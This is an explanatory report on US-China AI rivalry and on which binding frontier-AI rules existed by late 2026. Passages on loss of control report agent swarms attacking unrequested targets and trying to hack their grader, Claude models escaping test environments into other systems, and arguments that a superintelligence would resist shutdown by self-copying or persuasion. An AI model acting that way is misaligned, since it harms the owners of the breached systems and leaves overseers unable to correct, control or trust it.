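# AI Competition Between the United States and China and the Absence of Binding Rules

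## The claim, its terms and the two rivals

The United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in China. As of December 2026, no binding agreement between the two countries and no US federal statute governs how fast or how safely developers build the most capable systems. A binding rule is a law or treaty duty whose breach has legal consequences. The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By the end of that week, Trump had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety,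 despite progress at a summit with its president, Xi Jinping, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

One common explanation for the absence of binding rules is the rivalry itself. In the simplest version of this claim, each government fears that the other will gain a decisive lead in AI, one so large that the country behind could neither catch up nor resist. A rule that slows domestic developers seems to help the rival, so neither government accepts one. Both push ahead with fewer safeguards, which raises the danger for both, including the country in the lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains security by giving up safety oversight. The article's title, a play on the Cold War's mutually assured destruction, refers to what happens when several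 countries hold that belief at once.

The claim has at least five links:

1. Rules are missing. No law or treaty sets limits on the most capable systems that both countries' developers must obey.
2. Rivalry helps keep them out. Politicians who might otherwise regulate hold back because of the other country.
3. Competitors cut safety work. Developers test less, or release sooner, than they would if nobody were close behind.
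4. States come to fear one another. Steps that one takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe and respond in kind, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.
5. Both could lose. The outcome might ruin the winner along with the loser.

Each of these can be false even if the others are true. Congress might decline to regulate AI for reasons that have little to do with China. Abiri considers the rivalry argument very influential, but also says it survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If so, the absence of rules is weaker evidence for the power of rivalry than it seems. Developers could skimp on safety purely to beat a domestic competitor. Two states could also go to war over AI without intending to, even if every laboratory in both countries did its safety work perfectly.

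Fierce competition does not always produce dangerous products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of drug makers, who are under great pressure to reach the market first but rarely compete by cutting safety, because regulators can refuse a drug and injured patients can sue. The claim about safety work therefore depends heavily on the claim about missing rules, since competition does harm where companies face no serious penalty for carelessness.

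### What the two countries are building

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, whereas older systems did one job, such as recognising faces. A model that was at the frontier last year may be unremarkable now.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Many writers put a milestone before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might then surpass humans by as much as humans surpass frogs or fieldmice. Nobody has built it yet. In Washington, the term can also mean AI in general, because an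 executive order of September 2026 renamed AI "super intelligence" across the federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). An American official who uses the term may therefore be referring to existing AI, such as a chatbot.

Computing power matters to the contest because developers need it both to train AI models and to run them. In deep learning, the dominant method, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers in a very large network using huge quantities of data. For at least a decade, more data and computation have steadily produced better models. A country with more computing power can also run more copies of a finished model.

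Specialised chips do this arithmetic, and a large share of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan, whose disputed status was already a possible cause of war between China and the United States. Washington restricts the sale of highly capable chips to China, but Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting the American company Nvidia ship its H200 chip there under certain conditions. Chips are easier to stop at a border than data or ideas because they are physical goods. This advantage may not last, since better algorithms could eventually let developers reach superintelligence on widely available hardware.

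The usual reason given for fearing a lead of a few months is feedback. AI systems already do part of the work of designing their successors, and if each generation speeds up the next, a small head start could grow into an enormous one. Researchers call the extreme case an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of this feedback. His position gives him a close view of the process and a commercial interest in how people see it. Some writers go further and argue that whoever reaches superintelligence first could dominate the world. The sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite reply that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything, and that spies could soon wipe out a lead.

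### Losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. Developers train a model partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a capable model may find unintended ways to collect the reward. It may also acquire a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. The difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend is called the alignment problem. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to that facing an anthill in the path of a hydroelectric project, where the person in charge floods the ants without bearing them any grudge.

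Rendall and colleagues think that trying to switch off a superintelligence would fail. Being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal it had, so it would have a strong reason to spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it on. No such system exists, and they accept that nobody knows whether its goals would clash with human ones.

Milder failures have already occurred. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so this was misbehaviour rather than a full loss of control. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the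 same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

If loss of control is a real possibility, a country could finish first, lose control of its own system and gain nothing. An outcome that ruins both the winner and the loser is called mutual loss, and both Chinese and American media have carried warnings about it. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports interviews with Chinese experts who warned that no winner could escape the risks. In the same week, analysts said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the two countries could drive all of humanity "off a cliff".

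### Three contests that share a name

People use the word "race" for at least three different things, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

AI companies compete for market share and investors' money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes this as an outright race among a handful of unencumbered firms, and notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. Being early brings further rewards, including the best staff, more data and a say in the industry's standards. No one doubts that this contest is real, and it would continue even if China had no AI industry.

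States have long competed for economic and military strength, and AI is now one source of it. This competition has no end point, and a country can come second for decades and remain rich and secure. It is also hard to say who is winning. Trump says that the United States is "leading China in AI", and American systems do seem to be ahead, though observers dispute the size and meaning of the lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slight edge in models should be treated as decisive when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also count.

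The third contest would be a race to superintelligence. Unlike the others, it would have something like a finishing line and possibly only one winner. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The two countries may not be in such a race, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, do not think that a race to AGI is under way, though they grant that the rhetoric has moved in that direction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

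A Chinese subsidy for factory robots would be good evidence of economic rivalry but almost no evidence of a race to build superintelligence. An early product launch in San Francisco may be a response to a nearby competitor more than to China. The contests share a pressure that writers on AI call race dynamics, in which each competitor has a reason to go faster or take more risk because another may get ahead.

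### Bakeries and restaurants

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its standard situations often come up in arguments about AI, and both are easier to understand without AI in them.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither competed. Two bakeries on the same street could face one if both owners would like Sundays off. If both close, customers buy their bread on Saturday and neither shop loses trade. If only one closes, the other takes its regulars, who in this example are worth more to an owner than a free day. Each owner reasons that opening will win customers if the other shop closes and keep them if it opens. Both therefore open, and they sell about as much bread in seven days as they would have sold in six.

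In a trust game, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to compete if the other competes. For example, two groups sit at neighbouring tables in a small restaurant, and each wants only to hear its own conversation. Each group prefers to talk quietly while the other does, because it gains nothing by shouting alone, but once one table gets loud, the other has to raise its voice.

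An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. The bakeries have one equilibrium, in which both shops are open. The restaurant has two, one quiet and one loud, and the diners may end up in either.

This difference matters for any attempt to fix things by agreement. A promise between the bakers is fragile because each would profit from breaking it. A town by-law that shut both shops on Sundays, with a fine large enough to hurt, would work much better. The diners need only some assurance that the other table will stay quiet, though a false alarm can be enough to make them raise their voices. Much of the argument over AI is about which situation the rivals are in, and researchers have built formal models of both.

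An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that produced it. Grey and Segerie describe externalities in AI, where a company can keep the profits from a risky product while society bears much of the harm. They also describe free-riding, in which each company or country benefits when others spend money on safety and would rather not spend its own.

### Three positions

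The people who argue about all this fall, roughly, into three camps.

Some, including the Trump administration, hold that the United States must stay ahead. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race. Others want the two governments to negotiate limits, ranging from shared safety standards to a temporary ban on building superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to such a ban. A third group doubts that the two countries are racing toward the same goal. Its members think this story is mostly an American invention, and some fear that repeating it could make it true.

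The camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing and also want the two countries to cooperate on safety. Amodei is harder to place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The same essay calls for Washington to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

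## Which AI rules were binding by late 2026

By December 2026, frontier developers had some legal duties. California could fine a developer for failing to publish a safety plan, and the European Union could impose a much larger fine for failing to assess a model's dangers. China could suspend a public chatbot whose provider had skipped the required security assessment. The claim that rules are missing is therefore too broad, and how much of it is true depends on what these laws cover.

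Most AI law governs use, meaning the products a company sells and what customers do with them. Rules on development cover the training of a model and the tests its developer runs in-house. The distinction matters for loss of control because a model can do damage during a test. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A law that covers only products on the market would not apply to such tests.

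### Pledges and a short-lived duty to report

In July 2023, under President Joe Biden, seven companies made safety pledges at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and report publicly on what the systems could and could not do. They would also guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a network learns in training. (Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.)

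The pledges affected development because companies agreed to test models before release. But they included no test that a model had to pass and no penalty for companies that broke them. The announcement said an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow. The order came within months, but Congress never passed the legislation.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can put duties on private companies only where a statute gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation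 model". Roughly, this meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception.

Until the department wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers had to report:

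- training runs that were planned or under way, and how they protected them;
- who held the weights, and how securely;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, along with any measures taken in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

The order's reporting requirement is the closest the federal government has come to a binding rule on frontier development. It applied while a model was still in training, and under the Defense Production Act a wilful refusal to supply information is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But the order only required companies to inform the government and gave officials no power to stop training or release, so a company could report an alarming test result, carry on training the model and then release it.

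Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but had not finished it, so the reporting duty lapsed. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN described Biden's order as "light-touch" and weaker than many experts had wanted. That description is fair, but no later federal measure has required as much of frontier developers.

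### Washington against the states

The Trump administration then moved against state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order led to a litigation task force at the Justice Department, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). The department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI challenging a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

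The December order puts no duty on developers, and it cannot strike down a state law by itself, since that takes a court or an act of Congress. The Colorado case has little to do with frontier safety, because the law at issue covers how AI is used, specifically in unfair decisions about people.

In March 2026, the White House (2026) sent Congress a legislative framework that proposed broad federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. It would have barred states from regulating AI development, because such development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. It would also have barred them from penalising a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. States would have kept their general laws against fraud and for the protection of children, their control over where data centres go, and the right to set terms for their own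 use of AI.

The framework advised Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules. Its main recommendation on frontier models was that national-security agencies should have enough expertise to understand them and should plan for any dangers in consultation with the developers. If Congress had enacted the framework as written, it would have eliminated state duties on frontier developers without creating any federal ones.

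Members of Congress drafted other versions. A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years and written existing federal programmes into statute (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft in September went further. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Their draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

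Neither draft had become law by December 2026. The Senate draft would have set the first real federal limit on what a developer may release, by allowing releases to be blocked. But blocking a release would not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, including to help build the next one.

### Testing by invitation

The federal government gained a role in testing models in 2026, but only with the developers' consent. Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. CGTN reports that concern about this model prompted the executive order Trump signed on 2 June.

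The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It works roughly as follows:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of tests and a threshold based on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar work.
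3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to other trusted partners. News reports usually described them as a period before public release, so the government may see a model somewhat earlier than those reports suggest. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and technology companies had pressed for 14.

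Officials may learn a lot from this arrangement, but they cannot require developers to take part. The order provides that its testing section does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model. A developer that declines faces no penalty, but Taft suggests that participation may become an industry norm, which would put some commercial pressure on a company that stayed out.

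The threshold is also narrow because it depends only on cyber capabilities. A model would not qualify for being able to help someone design a pathogen or for resisting being switched off. Biden's reporting duty had covered both biological weapons and the evasion of human control.

Parts of the June order are legally binding on the federal government. Civilian agencies must follow new directives on defending their own networks, and the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on fraud, identity theft and computer crime. Those laws apply to everyone and carry prison sentences. But they generally require intent, so they are poorly suited to cases where a model breaks into a system nobody told it to attack.

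Outsiders cannot easily judge how the testing works in practice. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the White House finished the framework by its early August deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself, though an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

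In September a coalition of organisations asked the administration to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the document while it tries to turn safeguards into law. The request seems reasonable even to people who prefer voluntary testing, since nobody outside the process can tell whether it is enough without knowing what it involves.

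### The September accord

The full title of the voluntary accord of 29 September is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

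1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls work.
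4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. Trump mentioned a board to oversee the safety of AI tools but did not say who would sit on it.

The accord covers training as well as deployment and is fairly specific, for an industry pledge, about who should check whom. But it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and the auditors who examine a company's controls have no power to hold back a model. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that falls short. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The accord is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 pledges, which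 included public reporting.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, because it creates no new regulatory requirement and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. A public promise can still have some legal weight, since a company that misleads its customers about safety may break consumer-protection law, which already applied before the accord.

The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported. For now, the text supports Sacks's reading better, because it sets no date or condition for turning the promises into law.

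### California, New York and Illinois

The states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. Its heaviest duties apply to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

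SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so part of the law covers systems that are not for sale. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

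Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's heaviest duties. A bigger limitation is that each company writes its own standard. California can punish a company for breaking its published framework, but the company may weaken that framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore binds companies to be candid and consistent, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

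New York's RAISE Act was not yet binding in December 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers above the same revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the law's main requirements as published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped this prohibition in amendments agreed with the governor. It would have limited how dangerous a released model could be, which SB 53 does not do.

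Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. The September accord contains a similar promise of outside auditing, but Illinois will require the audits by law.

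So only California's law had taken effect by late 2026. A federal statute along the lines of the March framework could cancel all three.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law that frontier developers face outside China. It entered into force in 2024 and applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies. These companies must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

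Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
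- protect the model against theft.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which could plausibly change its behaviour. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In September 2026, American senators were still trying to draft legislation for a similar power over unsafe models.

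The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Once a company sells the model in Europe, it has to account for how it built and tested the model. A company can largely avoid these duties by keeping its most capable system in-house or offering it only outside Europe.

Europe has also been loosening the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to dates as late as August 2028, and European lawmakers took up the proposal in 2026. Those rules mostly concern how AI is used, and the proposal left the central duties for frontier models in place, so the loosening matters less for loss of control than it might seem.

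### China

China has had binding national rules on generative AI since August 2023, and in that respect regulates more heavily than the US federal government. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. All providers must use lawful training data and keep their systems from producing banned content, including material that threatens the political order. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service, and other Chinese laws impose further penalties.

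A second set of rules, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible to users, while others are stored in the file's metadata.

These rules mainly cover content and public order. They can delay a Chinese product, since a public service may need official clearance first, but the Interim Measures exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a far more capable model and run it internally without triggering them.

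China, like the United States, relies mostly on voluntary measures to address the dangers specific to frontier AI. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that cover testing and security. A governance framework that Chinese standards bodies updated in September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is guidance and creates no penalties. China does have AI rules, but they do not prove that it restrains frontier development.

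### Declarations and treaties

International agreements cover more countries but require less of them. In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but took on no duties beyond a general resolve to cooperate. Later summits, including those in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi a year later, also produced only voluntary declarations. China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States refused to.

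Companies made the most demanding promise at these meetings. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below those levels. Because this promise covers development and includes companies from both countries, it is closer in substance to a shared limit than anything in law. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and no authority can enforce them.

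The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are in use. The United States signed it under Biden, but signing alone does not bind a country to a treaty's duties. China has not signed. The treaty largely excludes national security and research on systems not yet in use, so it would do little to restrain a race to superintelligence even if both countries became parties.

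The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI, and a regular dialogue for governments to discuss AI governance. Neither can make law, and the Assembly's own resolutions on AI are recommendations.

### What the existing rules leave open

Companies in California must disclose their safety plans, and those selling in Europe must assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. Illinois will also require audits. A company could meet every requirement now in force and still develop models as fast as its money and chips allowed. None of these rules caps a new model's capability or the computing power that goes into it, requires a developer to get permission before training a model, or makes it wait after a worrying result before training the next one.

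American export controls are a partial exception, since they are binding and may slow development in China. But they apply to only one side and are meant to preserve an American lead.

No single binding limit applies to every competitor. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe have the same duties there. But they can build more powerful systems at home without accepting those duties.

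## How competition with China is used to argue against safety rules

When someone proposes stricter rules for AI developers in the United States, American politicians and companies often argue that the rules would slow those developers and that China would gain from the delay. Officials then tend to drop the rules, weaken them or make them voluntary.

The proposed rule and its outcome are usually on the public record. Opponents can only estimate how much the rule would slow AI development and how much it would benefit China, and they rarely give figures for either. It is also hard to tell whether the argument changed anyone's mind, because a rule that is rejected after someone cites China may have been opposed for other reasons too.

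### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the same day in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that R1 proved Trump right and that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

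DeepSeek's R1 gave Sacks a better argument for repealing the order, but it cannot explain the decision. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

In February 2025 the administration asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition.

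America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by saying that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraged states from regulating AI. The companies had wanted much of this, but the administration had favoured deregulation since its first week, so the overlap is weak evidence that their letters influenced the plan. The plan used the race to justify sparing companies from duties, but it still backed federal research into controlling AI systems and government testing of frontier models for national-security risks.

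### The fight over state laws

The China argument has a mixed record against state laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected instead that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that relies mainly on disclosure. Nothing in this history shows that concern about China influenced his decisions.

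In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri recounts that its supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. Concerns about federalism and child safety outweighed that argument in the Republican-controlled Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, wanted states to keep their power to protect children and performers.

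Republicans tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The White House then acted without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. Trump's December order set up the litigation task force and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

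In May 2026, before any court had ruled on Colorado's AI Act, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public and, according to the privacy group, drops many safety and testing requirements. Polis had voiced reservations about the original when he signed it in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department were both suing the state. His reservations and the lawsuits could explain the retreat even if competition with China played no part.

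People who want to override state laws often combine two complaints, that the laws differ and that they are too strict. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, has said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. Complying with fifty different sets of rules could be expensive. But a strict national law would eliminate the patchwork as well as a lenient one would, so this argument supports uniform rules rather than weak ones.

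The politics had shifted by December 2026, with Democrats about to take over the House. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Any of them would probably have to survive a presidential veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) presents the political shift as an opening for light-touch legislation that does not sacrifice innovation.

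### Twelve days in 2026

The drafting of the June 2026 order is the best-documented case, because several people involved described it to reporters, mostly anonymously. The May draft let developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before release, and it already contained the clause against mandatory licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), which examines a leaked copy, argues that Washington could hardly have written a milder measure on frontier AI.

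Sacks had left his White House post in March but still advised the administration, and officials who had briefed him on the draft order believed he supported it. *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that on the evening of Wednesday 20 May, the day before the planned signing, Sacks began voicing concern that the voluntary review might one day become mandatory, and that he called Trump the next morning without telling White House staff. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that federal review before release would slow innovation and harm the United States in its race with China.

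The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

Trump made the China objection on the record, and a senior official and another source say that Sacks made it in private. It is less clear how much the objection mattered. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend. An industry source asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding security flaws.

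Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both run companies that develop frontier models, also spoke to Trump in those last hours. Musk denied killing the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reports that their competitors Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the voluntary testing. The industry was therefore split over a measure that Sacks opposed partly on its behalf. Kahn also cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, published the poll, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

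Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped revive it, and executives at several large AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off a framework for ever. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* found few substantive changes beyond the cut from 90 days to 30. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes Sacks calling that cut "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply "without delaying new model releases".

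The objection therefore delayed the order by twelve days and shortened a voluntary review by 60 days. The May draft was already voluntary, so the objection did not turn a mandatory rule into a voluntary one. Sacks may have had more influence earlier. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some officials had pushed for mandatory testing, that Sacks secured the voluntary version, and that he was among those who pushed for the clause against licensing. The delay also held up talks with China about a similar testing framework, which Bessent wanted to explore. WIRED reports that those talks had to wait until Washington had settled its own policy.

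Trump kept using the argument, writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). Yet by early December his administration's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say a Senate bill requiring a licence for advanced models would, in effect, formalise what the administration was already doing. Officials who talk of a race will evidently still supervise developers more closely if they are worried enough about what the models can do.

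### Who gains from the argument

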